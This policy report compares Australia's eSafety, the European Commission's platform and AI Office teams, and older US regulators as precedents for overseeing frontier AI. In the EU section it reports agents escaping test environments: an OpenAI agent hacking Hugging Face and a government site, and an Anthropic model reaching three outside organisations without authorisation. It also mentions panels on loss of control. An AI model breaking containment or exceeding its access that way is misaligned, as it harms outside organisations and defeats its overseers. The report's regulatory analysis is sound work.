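eSafety had already moved against another kind of AI company. In September 2025 it formally warned a UK-based provider of "nudify" services, which Australians were visiting about 100,000 times a month. Schoolchildren had used them to make sexual deepfakes of classmates, and the provider advertised features for undressing "any girl" and a "schoolgirl" option. According to eSafety, the provider had broken an industry standard by failing to stop people creating child sexual exploitation material.

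This ground was closer to the harm than those available to the FTC and Ofcom, which pursued such sites over missing removal forms and weak age checks. It also worked, at least for a while, as the provider had withdrawn from Australia by November. The services later returned under a new owner, with age checks.

The first enforcement action under the March 2026 codes was also against a nudify service. Its provider, based in Argentina, had ignored eSafety's approaches, and in May eSafety (2026) gave it 14 days to introduce age checks. The service and two associated services blocked Australian users instead. In early June eSafety issued a similar direction to another company, which promised to comply. By then the seven most popular nudify services in Australia had left or taken steps to comply, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*.

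Few regulators have had clearer results against small foreign companies. But the 2026 directions were meant to keep children out. A service that checks ages properly can return, and an adult could then presumably use it on a photo of a colleague. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said these tools have "absolutely no positive use case", and the government announced in September 2025 that it intended to ban them. Until it does, eSafety is enforcing an age limit on them.

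eSafety's dealings with Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, may matter more for frontier oversight. Australians had downloaded models from the site and used them to make sexual images of children, including real victims of abuse. After eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms so that anyone who uploads a model must take steps to prevent its misuse for child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must act when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can take enforcement action if it doesn't.

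Here eSafety was regulating the distribution of models themselves, not a chatbot or website built on them. A frontier regulator would face the same problem with any powerful model that its developer releases for download. New terms can't recall the copies people already have. They also depend on Hugging Face finding out that a model is dangerous, and somebody would first have to test a model to discover that it is good at hacking.

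### What eSafety learned about models

eSafety now knows more about how companies assemble an AI product than the law strictly required it to find out. It knows that one chatbot may run on several models from different makers, that companies often put filters on some of these and forget others, and that a company of seven people can run a service with almost no safety staff. It has also learned to treat training data, prompts and replies as separate places where a safeguard can fail. An official who had worked on the inquiry would have a head start in reading a frontier developer's safety documents.

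eSafety learned much less from the inquiry about what the models could do. It asked only about models the companies had deployed, not those still in testing. The four companies are small, and most were adapting models built by others, so none could have told eSafety much about how a developer trains a frontier model.

The companies that could are mostly the makers of general-purpose assistants. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion. Just over half of the children who had used either had done so for something a companion might offer, such as advice on a personal problem or a chat about their feelings. Inman Grant said the line between assistants and companions was beginning to blur. If eSafety turns to the services children use most, it may next question much larger developers.

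White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists the duties that Australia is now planning for frontier developers: security controls during development and deployment, third-party evaluation of models, continuing disclosure of the developer's safety framework, and incident reports. eSafety asked the makers of AI companions about some of these matters. It gave them a list of AI safety frameworks and asked which they used (none used any on the list), and it asked what they had fixed after red-teaming. Nomi answered that it had held back models that failed tests for self-harm. A frontier regulator would want this kind of information, but it would also want to know the pass mark.

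A frontier AI regulator would have to go further than eSafety did, even on the questions they share. eSafety asked whether companies had red-teamed their models against three kinds of content. For a model that might help with a cyberattack, a regulator would need to know how skilled the testers were, how long they had, how often they got past the safeguards, and what the model could do once they had. It would probably want to repeat some of the tests. eSafety did not list model theft or a company's internal use of its own model among its subjects.

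The law might let eSafety ask a little more than it has. Under the expectations, as Gordon and Levitan describe them, providers should also minimise the use of generative AI to "facilitate activity that is unlawful or harmful". Breaking into a company's network is unlawful, so on a broad reading eSafety could ask a developer how it prevents its chatbot from helping someone do this. The notices covered only sexual material and self-harm, and eSafety probably lacks the staff to judge an answer about anything else.

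### A departing commissioner and a new regulator

Inman Grant worked at Microsoft, Twitter and Adobe before becoming commissioner, and has led eSafety for about ten years. That background helps her question technology companies because she knows how they make decisions about safety and where they tend to save money. It also fits the agency's Safety by Design programme, which encourages companies to prevent harm while building a product. However, her industry experience is in software and social media, and testing frontier models is a newer field.

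She seems to see the gap herself. In a November 2026 statement marking her ten years, she said that online safety regulators need stronger technical skills and the power to examine AI systems independently, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. She argued that company policies and assurances can't establish whether safeguards work. Her agency's best work on AI, the companion inquiry, rested almost entirely on company assurances, so she comes close to criticising it. She is also asking for more power, but the evidence supports her request.

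*Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) describes the eSafety Commissioner as outgoing and reports that a committee could take over the agency's work. The change is connected with a bill to create a digital duty of care. In July 2026 ministers said the duty would put the onus on AI companies to "build in safety by design", according to a statement from the Attorney-General's Department.

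The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 October 2026, with an amendment that would require services to protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage a child to depend on them in place of people. The amendment doesn't prohibit children from using AI chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The bill then went to the Senate, where its prospects were unclear because the opposition Coalition had said it would vote against it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026).

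If this amendment becomes law, eSafety could learn more about models from it than from anything it has done so far. Keyword filters can't detect whether a chatbot fosters dependence, so a tester would have to pose as a lonely 13-year-old, hold long conversations with the chatbot, repeat them many times, and decide what counts as too much attachment. This would be a kind of capability evaluation, or at least a behavioural one, and eSafety would have to design it or learn to judge other people's designs.

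The government has given technical work on frontier AI to other bodies. In late 2025 the industry minister announced an AI Safety Institute that would carry out technical assessments, work with other countries and publish research (Ayres, 2025). The institute was slow to start and had only recently appointed a general manager by July 2026 (Fraser, 2026). eSafety and the institute don't appear to have published a joint test or an agreement on who does what. They could help each other, since eSafety can compel companies to answer questions and the institute is supposed to be able to check the answers.

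On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator for frontier companies. In June an OpenAI agent had got into a government website that publishes health statistics, and OpenAI didn't tell the government until September. The planned standards would require quick reports of such incidents, including cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) adds that they would include independent checks of frontier models.

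Australia's government chose to set up a new regulator for frontier AI even though it already had an experienced online regulator that had questioned AI companies about their models and driven several AI services out of the country. A security breach prompted the decision, and that has little to do with eSafety's work. Three weeks earlier, when Inman Grant was due to give evidence to a federal inquiry into AI, The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026) reported that she was calling for better protection of young and vulnerable people from harmful AI content.

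## The European Commission, where content and model supervisors share a directorate

Australia's government is creating a new regulator for frontier AI and leaving online content to eSafety. One department of the European Commission already does both jobs. The Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT) enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms, and its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Both groups of officials answer to the same director-general and commissioner, so if experience with content regulation helps an authority oversee frontier models, the effect should be easier to see here than anywhere else.

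### The organisation chart

DG CONNECT had 852 employees in 2025. The AI Office is one of its directorates, and two others enforce the Digital Services Act. One of these two focuses on markets and also enforces the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the biggest platforms, while the other focuses on risks to society. The content and model supervisors therefore work in the same large department but in different directorates.

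The commissioner in charge is Henna Virkkunen. A European Commission list of her personal advisers assigns Werner Stengg the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act, and "AI safety and enforcement". Stengg also covers cloud computing, e-commerce and competition policy. Officials who want to coordinate the rules on online content and AI can therefore contact one adviser about both, though that adviser probably has limited time.

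The Commission's decision founding the AI Office, reproduced in AALEP's *The European Artificial Intelligence Office*, calls for AI Act enforcement to be "fully coordinated" with enforcement of the Digital Services Act where both apply. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, write that the AI Office and the platform teams "have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes". They don't describe a particular failure, and they want to take enforcement away from the Commission, so they have a reason to stress its faults. But the AI Office and the platform teams both have a clear interest in deepfakes, and if they find it hard to cooperate there, they will probably find it harder on subjects that only one of them understands.

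### Staff and recruitment

The platform side is the larger of the two. In 2025 the Commission recruited 80 people to enforce the Digital Services Act, of whom 54 joined DG CONNECT and the rest went to its offices in the member states, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). They arrived later than planned, so the year's supervisory work came to about 138 full-time posts. Hiring was also slower than forecast in 2024, when the Commission took on 51 people, according to Euronews (2025). Money is less of a problem, because fees from the platforms covered €42.6 million of the €46.1 million that enforcement cost in 2025.

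The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave those figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU could cope with models like Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Around August, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported 71 people in the two units that enforce the AI Act, the safety unit and one for regulation and compliance. About half the office works on enforcement, and the platform side has roughly twice as many people.

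The Commission plans to hire about 40 more enforcement staff for those two units in 2027, if the budget allows. The criteria in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) suggest that it expects experience of platform regulation to help legal officers more than technology specialists. Legal officers need at least two years' work on EU digital, competition or product safety law, including hands-on experience of audits, investigations or other compliance checks. A lawyer who had spent two years on Digital Services Act cases would fit well. Technology specialists should know about areas such as evaluating models, protecting them from theft or assessing their use in cyberattacks, and regulatory experience is only "an asset" for them.

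In the same document, the Commission says it will keep applicants' details for vacancies in "the Platforms directorate", apparently a copying error from an old advertisement for Digital Services Act staff. This is weak evidence of transfer between the two sides, but there isn't much else in public. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a count of officials who have moved from platform enforcement to the AI Office, or described a method that one side took from the other.

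Recruiting technical experts from outside has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes this to the rule that staff must be EU citizens, pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and a shortage of European specialists. The Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser on AI in late 2024. *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the post was still empty the following May despite "dozens of applications". By the time the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor.

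The jobs planned for 2027 come with one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. It estimates that a contract agent costs about €127,000 a year, including office space, IT and social contributions, which a frontier developer could easily beat. Contract agents also do about two-thirds of the supervisory work on the platform side. If their contracts have a similar limit, the Commission will lose much of what they learn about investigating technology companies when they leave, unless the AI Office hires them first.

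To fill some of the gap, the Commission has appointed a panel of 60 outside experts, most of them academics, who advise the AI Office and can alert it to serious risks. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists subjects including capability evaluation, offensive hacking and the measurement of computing power, but not content moderation. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about developers losing control of their models, people's continued ability to monitor what models do, and AI that improves itself. The Commission went to AI researchers for help with these subjects, even though it had well over a hundred platform supervisors in the same department.

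### The algorithmic transparency centre

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) seems well placed to connect content and model supervisors. Since 2023 its scientists have helped investigators understand the algorithms that platforms use to recommend and moderate posts. It belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, so it is outside DG CONNECT. It also has a role under the AI Act. The Commission names it alongside the member states' representatives on the AI Board, which coordinates national authorities.

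Whether they are auditing a recommender system or evaluating an AI model, investigators have to run the system to learn how it behaves, because they can't learn this from reading its code. They also depend on the company for much of their access. But a recommender system chooses among existing posts, so investigators can study its choices without testing whether it could plan a cyberattack.

ECAT seems to play a supporting role, judging by its share of the platforms' fees. In 2025 it received €1 million of these fees, while the EU's intellectual property office received €5 million to advise on counterfeits and similar infringements. ECAT presumably also gets funding from the Joint Research Centre.

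The Commission is building new capacity for frontier models. It has announced a call for an "EU evaluation capacity" that would cover cybersecurity, support the AI Office and start work in 2027 (European Commission, 2026). Separate rules, in force since 10 August 2026, set out how a developer must give evaluators access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The new call may mean that ECAT was not ready to evaluate frontier models, but cybersecurity was never ECAT's subject, so the Commission might have needed new capacity anyway. Zenner and Koomen are more hopeful about ECAT and think it could give platform and AI enforcers a shared pool of experts.

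### The EU's case against X over Grok

The Commission opened a case over Grok on 26 January 2026, two weeks after Ofcom did. It had been preparing since the last quarter of 2025. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the risks that X may have failed to assess and reduce when it put Grok on its platform, including gender-based violence, serious harm to physical and mental well-being, and the spread of illegal content such as manipulated sexual images.

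One of the charges is closer to frontier oversight. Before X deployed Grok's features, it had to send the Commission a special risk assessment of them, because they would have a "critical impact" on the platform's risks. The Commission is investigating whether X did this. UK law also requires platforms to assess the risks of major changes in advance, but under the EU duty the regulator should receive the assessment before release. A frontier regulator would want the same kind of document for a new model, but this duty covered only the addition of Grok to X. xAI could have trained the model, tested it and used it internally without sending the Commission anything under this law.

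If X doesn't change its service enough, the Commission can impose measures before the case ends, or it can accept commitments from the company (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The Commission had probably not reached a final decision by 1 September, since Zenner and Koomen's paper from that day discusses how little fines affect X but mentions only one under the Digital Services Act, €120 million from an earlier case.

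The Commission opened that earlier case in December 2023 and fined X in December 2025, after two years of investigation, according to MLex's *As EU DSA enforcement ramps up, 2026 will be a crucial year*. The breaches were fairly simple, such as misleading blue ticks and a poor archive of advertisements. The fine was the first under the Digital Services Act, although the Commission had opened 19 formal proceedings by then. If the Grok case takes as long as the earlier X case, a decision would come in early 2028.

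The Commission's summary of the Grok case does not mention the AI Office. The office's enforcement powers did not begin until more than six months later, though its experts may have given informal advice. The best-known EU case about a frontier developer's chatbot therefore seems to have begun as a platform case, and platform staff are learning about AI from it. In February, Prabhat Agarwal, who runs one of the Digital Services Act directorates, named generative AI as a key issue for the year's enforcement, according to *GenAI, design features are key for 2026 DSA enforcement, commission official says* (Brandstätter, 2026).

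### AI inside very large platforms

The rules in force since the summer of 2026 bring content and model supervision closer together. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, gave the AI Office direct supervision of some AI systems as well as general-purpose models. Under the resulting division, as Politis describes it, the AI Office oversees any system whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and any system built into a very large platform or search engine. National authorities oversee most of the rest, and the EU's data protection supervisor handles systems that EU institutions use.

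Grok on X now has two supervisors in the same department. The platform directorates can ask whether X assessed the risk of illegal images spreading on its site, while the AI Office can ask whether the chatbot follows the AI Act. If a bank builds a customer service chatbot on a model from OpenAI, a national authority supervises the chatbot and the AI Office supervises the model. The division makes sense in principle, but X could receive similar questions about Grok from two directorates, and each might assume the other was dealing with a problem.

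The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the subject's consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. It in effect gives the AI Office, the EU's model supervisor, a mandate over harmful content from the systems it supervises, which is the reverse of asking a content regulator to oversee models.

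Some of that work could be good practice for testing safeguards against more dangerous requests. But the office has only 71 enforcement staff. Deepfakes produce victims, complaints and headlines every week, while a model that might escape its developer's control produces very few before it escapes. If ministers and journalists keep asking about deepfakes, managers will find it hard to protect time for work on loss of control.

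The platform directorates could also supervise a frontier developer directly if the Commission designated its chatbot under the Digital Services Act. The Commission can designate a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. By the end of 2025 it had designated 22 platforms and two search engines, none of them a standalone chatbot, and in January 2026 it added WhatsApp. A popular chatbot that searches the web is an obvious candidate. Its developer would then have to assess the service's risks, including risks to public security, and platform staff would have to evaluate that assessment. The staff would learn more about models from this work than from another social network case, but only about a product that the public can use.

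### Agents that left the test environment

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and by 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The platform directorates had sent more than 80 such requests in 2025, so DG CONNECT had plenty of practice at writing them and following up on replies. This is probably the best candidate in the EU case for a skill that transferred from platform supervision to AI supervision, although nobody has confirmed that platform staff helped.

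OpenAI and Anthropic then faced more specific questions. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which is based largely on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the office's requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

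The AI Office is asking how a developer contains a model that may not have reached the public, which is frontier oversight in the full sense. By contrast, the FTC asked chatbot companies about testing for effects on children, and eSafety asked only about models already in use. The AI Office can also fine a company that breaks the AI Act up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisation based in the EU.

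Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development that a company does before it puts a model on the market. Both break-ins happened during tests, so on this argument the AI Office has nothing to enforce, however much damage the agents did. Hugging Face could still go to the police or sue, since hacking is illegal under other laws.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under the Act, companies that make the most powerful models must work out what could go wrong with them and try to prevent it. A developer that couldn't keep a model inside a test environment has presumably misjudged what the model could do, and that mistake may carry over into the version the developer sells. The exemption also seems less likely to apply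 if the company was testing a model already on the market.

Another possible answer is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in "real world conditions", and the two companies' agents hacked four real organisations. This answer seems less promising than the one about risk assessment, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its agents to attack outsiders.

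The EU's courts may have to settle the question. If they accept the lawyers' argument, the AI Office could question a developer about a released model but would struggle to act when a test of an unreleased one went wrong. Better staff wouldn't solve that, because the gap would be in the law. If a formal case took as long as the first one against X, the Commission would decide it around the end of 2028, after the AI Act's August 2028 deadline for the Commission to report on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources.

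### Political control

Zenner and Koomen note that Commission insiders like to stress the benefits of keeping policy and enforcement under one roof. Some of these benefits are plausible. Investigators under the Digital Services Act have learned to build a case file, keep trade secrets confidential and send a company preliminary findings before a decision, all of which AI Act cases also require. Google and Meta both run very large platforms and develop AI models, so DG CONNECT already knows many of their lawyers. But none of this requires platform staff to understand capability evaluations, and there is little sign that they have learned to conduct them from nearby colleagues who can.

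Supervisors who share a department are also subject to the same political pressures. The European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* says DG CONNECT's job is to "support, fund and regulate" digital technology, and the department wants Europe to become a leader in AI innovation. A finding that a European developer's model was too dangerous to sell would be awkward for officials who had funded the developer's research. RUSI saw a similar conflict in Britain's old technology department, which had to court the companies it was confronting.

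The Commission itself takes the final decisions, and it also negotiates on trade and security. Zenner and Koomen give two examples of how these roles can conflict. In 2025, after the US threatened tariffs, the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act. In early 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally ordered officials to delay a fine on Google that competition officials had already prepared. Neither case was about online content or AI models, but OpenAI and Anthropic are also American, and the same politicians would decide whether to fine them.

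The Commission has sometimes enforced its platform rules firmly. It fined X, and in February 2026 Table.Media's *DSA* (2026) noted "a certain zeal" in its enforcement, while warning that political influence remained a risk. Political leaders can also push officials to act faster when an incident frightens the public. Such pressure may have helped the AI Office send its first requests for information within a month, although these requests take little effort and can make a regulator look more active than it is.

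Zenner and Koomen would move enforcement into an independent Digital Enforcement Agency with 450 to 500 staff. About 350 would come from the Commission's planned teams for the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act. Zenner works for a member of the European Parliament, according to Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026), and so knows how hard the plan would be to pass, since the Commission would have to give up power and some national governments would resist. The agency would still separate the specialists, with about 180 people for online safety and 140 for general-purpose models and data.

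## Earlier regulators whose mandates grew or shrank

The four agencies took on AI too recently to show whether a narrow mandate tends to lead to a wider one, but some older regulators have histories long enough to be useful. American drug regulators began by checking labels and later decided which medicines companies could sell. Congress cut the FTC's powers over advertising to children in 1980, then gave it new powers over children's privacy in 1998. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), although the agency probably knew more about nuclear reactors than any other part of the government.

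These cases are few, mostly American, and well known because something dramatic happened to the agency. Few people write about regulators that became very good at their jobs, survived a scandal and kept the same powers. The cases therefore can't show how often competence leads to a wider mandate, though they can show that a particular route to one is possible or disprove a claim that mandates always grow in the same way.

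### From drug labels to drug approval

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned the sale across state lines of impure or falsely labelled food and drugs. Congress gave the work to the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry, which became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1930. The bureau already had skilled chemists. According to *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (Junod, 2018), the bureau's chief, Harvey Wiley, expected them to find violations by testing products, and thought offenders would change their practices once somebody explained the problem. But the bureau couldn't keep a new medicine off the market, and a company could sell one without testing it for safety.

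In the 1930s, FDA officials campaigned for a stronger law by exhibiting products that the existing law allowed. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, lists a worthless cure for diabetes, an eyelash dye that blinded a woman, and a radium tonic that slowly killed people who drank it. The bill for the new law still spent five years in Congress.

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a chemical relative of antifreeze and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Inspectors searched the country for the remaining bottles, but their legal ground for seizing them was that the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied the product contained alcohol. The following June, President Roosevelt signed a law that required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was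 safe before selling it. An application still took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

People usually explain new regulation as a response to disaster. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and Gisela Sin describe this "tragedy narrative", in which a shocking event rouses the public and politicians respond with regulation. The competing explanation, capture theory, is that industries shape regulation to suit themselves.

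In his history of the FDA, Carpenter argues that the tragedy narrative leaves out how the agency and its allies in Congress shaped the public's understanding of each disaster, as a former FDA employee explains in a review for Asterisk. Newspapers gave the elixir deaths limited coverage at first, partly because many of the victims were Black men. Public sympathy grew after a report, written with the Agriculture Department's help, drew attention to the death of a young white girl.

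The events of 1962 support Carpenter better. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to lower drug prices and tighten control of the industry had stalled. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, was holding up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries. Kefauver's subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, which published it in July. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the bill in October. Manufacturers now had to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. The FDA had drafted some of the new provisions, and most of the measures to increase price competition had disappeared, according to *Orphans in the Market*.

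Thalidomide's problem was safety, however, and Kelsey had stopped it under the 1938 law. Requiring proof of efficacy would have done little to help, since thalidomide worked as a sedative. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes drug researchers who believe the 1962 law would not have kept it off the market. The disaster explains why Congress acted that autumn, but not why it required proof of efficacy. It did so partly because officials and senators already had legislative text ready.

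Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a hostile account of the same history, says that FDA bureaucrats exploited opportunities to expand their influence. Carpenter admires the agency more, but the two accounts largely agree about how it grew. The officials had expertise, evidence and exhibits, but they waited five years for their law, which passed in 1938 only after people died. That limits how much influence either account can attribute to them.

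### eSafety's first years

eSafety grew without a single disaster of that kind. The conservative Coalition had promised a children's online safety commissioner before the 2013 election, and Parliament created the office in 2015. Its work was to protect children from serious cyberbullying on social media and to disrupt the distribution of child sexual abuse material (eSafety). It didn't start from nothing, because it took over an existing scheme for illegal online content from the broadcasting and telecoms regulator.

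In 2017 Parliament renamed the office and extended its remit to all Australians. The communications minister, Mitch Fifield (2017), said the office would help older people use the internet with confidence and set up a complaints service for victims of image-based abuse (the sharing of intimate pictures without consent). But he had explained in February that the scheme for removing cyberbullying material would "continue to be solely focused on children". Adults could therefore complain to the office before it had much power to help them. Parliament added civil penalties for image-based abuse in 2018.

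In March 2019 a gunman murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack. The Australian Parliament responded within weeks by passing a law on such footage and giving the commissioner power to issue notices about it. The Online Safety Act 2021 added a scheme for adults who suffer serious online abuse, as well as the reporting powers that eSafety later used on the makers of AI companions. eSafety's *Online Safety Act Fact sheet* presents the Act as a way to keep up with abuse as it spread from the major social networks to new platforms.

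eSafety is the best precedent for an agency that does a small job acceptably and gets a larger one, though it is less clear that competence was the reason. When ministers wanted somewhere for victims of image-based abuse to complain, eSafety was the obvious choice because it already took complaints about online material, whether or not it handled them especially well. Most of the early expansions also kept the same method, in which someone reported a piece of material and the office tried to get it removed. The law mainly changed who could complain and about what. The 2021 Act went further by letting eSafety ask companies how they run their services, but these were still online services that people use. Overseeing frontier AI models, a job Australia's government is giving to a new regulator, would have changed both the subject and the method.

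### The backlash against the FTC

The FTC's attempt to restrict children's advertising is the clearest warning for regulators who rely on the popularity of protecting children. In 1977 two advocacy groups asked the agency to ban television advertising of very sugary products to children. In *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, Westen (2006) recalls running the proceeding, begun in 1978, in which the agency's staff went further. The FTC proposed to ban all television advertising to children too young to understand that a commercial is trying to sell them something. For children of about eight to 11, it would have banned advertisements for sweets and other highly sugared products that damaged their teeth.

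The FTC had decades of relevant experience with misleading advertising, but most of it was in deception, which has a well-established legal test. *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade* (Foote and Mnookin, 1980) points out that the new proposal relied primarily on "unfairness", a standard with few legal precedents. On this view, a truthful advertisement for chocolate could be unfair to a five-year-old because the child can't evaluate it. That may well be right, but it would have let the FTC take most children's advertising off the air without showing that any of it was false.

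Broadcasters, advertisers, food companies and toy makers all fought the proposal. A *Washington Post* editorial called the FTC a "national nanny". Critics also had a regular opportunity to challenge the agency, because Congress had to renew its authorisation every three years. *The FTC in the 1980's* (Riegel, 1981) calls the authorisation bill the agency's "Achilles' heel" and describes how several industries that the FTC had investigated attacked it at the same time. Congress temporarily refused to approve the agency's operating budget. On 28 May 1980 President Carter signed the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, which stopped the FTC from basing a children's advertising rule on unfairness. Congress also cut the agency's authority over funeral homes, insurance, product standards and some trademarks, and gave itself a veto over new FTC rules. The Supreme Court struck down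 this kind of veto in 1983.

Children's advertising was therefore one grievance among several, and perhaps the FTC would have survived that fight if it had been the only one. When staff recommended dropping the proposal in 1981, they still believed that very young children couldn't judge advertising, but they had found no workable remedy. Few programmes had an audience made up mostly of children that young, so a ban would either have missed most of the advertisements those children saw or covered programmes made for older viewers.

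The defeat shaped the FTC's later work. According to the law firm Collier Shannon Scott, a "chastened Commission" rewrote its definition of unfairness during the episode. The agency must now show substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Congress put this test into law in 1994, and it would apply to any unfairness case against an AI developer.

### How the FTC became a privacy regulator

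When Americans began using the web in the 1990s, the United States had no general privacy law. The FTC began cautiously with deception, where its authority was safest. If a website says it won't share visitors' details and then does, the FTC can act against it for misleading them, even without a privacy statute. In August 1998 the agency settled its first internet privacy case, against GeoCities, which hosted people's web pages. It had accused GeoCities of misleading users, including children, about what it did with their personal information.

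In June 1998 the FTC published a survey of commercial websites. Most of the children's sites collected personal information from children, but few gave parents any control over it. The agency asked Congress for a law, and that October Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires websites to get a parent's permission before collecting personal information from children under 13. The FTC wrote the detailed rule and can seek civil penalties from companies that break it. Section 3 of the TAKE IT DOWN Act later gave it the same power for intimate images.

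No disaster comparable to the elixir deaths preceded the 1998 law. The FTC had also tried to protect children in 1978, so concern for them can't explain why it succeeded in 1998. This time it documented a problem, brought a case on familiar legal ground, and asked Congress for new authority instead of stretching its own. It also asked for much less, since a parental permission rule was a nuisance to websites, whereas an advertising ban would have threatened the income that paid for children's television.

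In 2000 a majority of the FTC's commissioners asked Congress for a broader law protecting the privacy of online consumers generally, but Congress didn't pass one. The agency still became the country's main privacy enforcer, largely by settling a series of cases, including one that cost Facebook $5 billion in 2019. It could bring similar cases against AI developers that break their safety promises, but a company can reduce that risk by promising less, and these cases wouldn't let the FTC decide what a safety policy should contain.

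The FTC did not appoint its first chief technologist, the computer scientist Edward Felten, until 2010, 12 years after the GeoCities case. Lawyers could do much of the work without one, because many early cases depended on comparing what a company had said with what it had done.

### The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had far more technical expertise than the Federal Trade Commission did in 1998, but it still lost its mandate. Congress created the AEC in 1946 to run the country's atomic programme, which was mainly military. In 1954 Congress also told it to encourage a commercial nuclear industry and to protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) that a single agency could not do these jobs together, and that the AEC gave priority to weapons and to promoting the industry.

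In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts had reservations, but the commissioners granted a construction permit. In the late 1960s critics wanted the agency to stop nuclear plants from heating rivers and lakes with their cooling water. The AEC replied that the law let it regulate only radiation, and the courts agreed. It then opposed bills that would have extended its authority unless they also covered coal and oil plants, because it feared putting nuclear power at a disadvantage. Its refusal helped turn environmentalists, who had been undecided about nuclear power, into opponents. An agency doesn't always want a wider mandate, as FTC chairman Ferguson's remarks about AI also suggest.

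Regulators were also a small part of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill that split the AEC, counted 1,400 people in the regulatory division out of the agency's 7,439. In fiscal 1974 the AEC spent $54 million on regulating civilian reactors and roughly $330 million on developing them. DG CONNECT has a milder version of this conflict between developing a technology and regulating it.

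An energy crisis, not an accident, led the United States to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its safety regulation. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon wanted a new agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, presumably faster. Opponents of nuclear power wanted to end an arrangement that one of them compared to letting a fox guard a henhouse. The separation suited both sides. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

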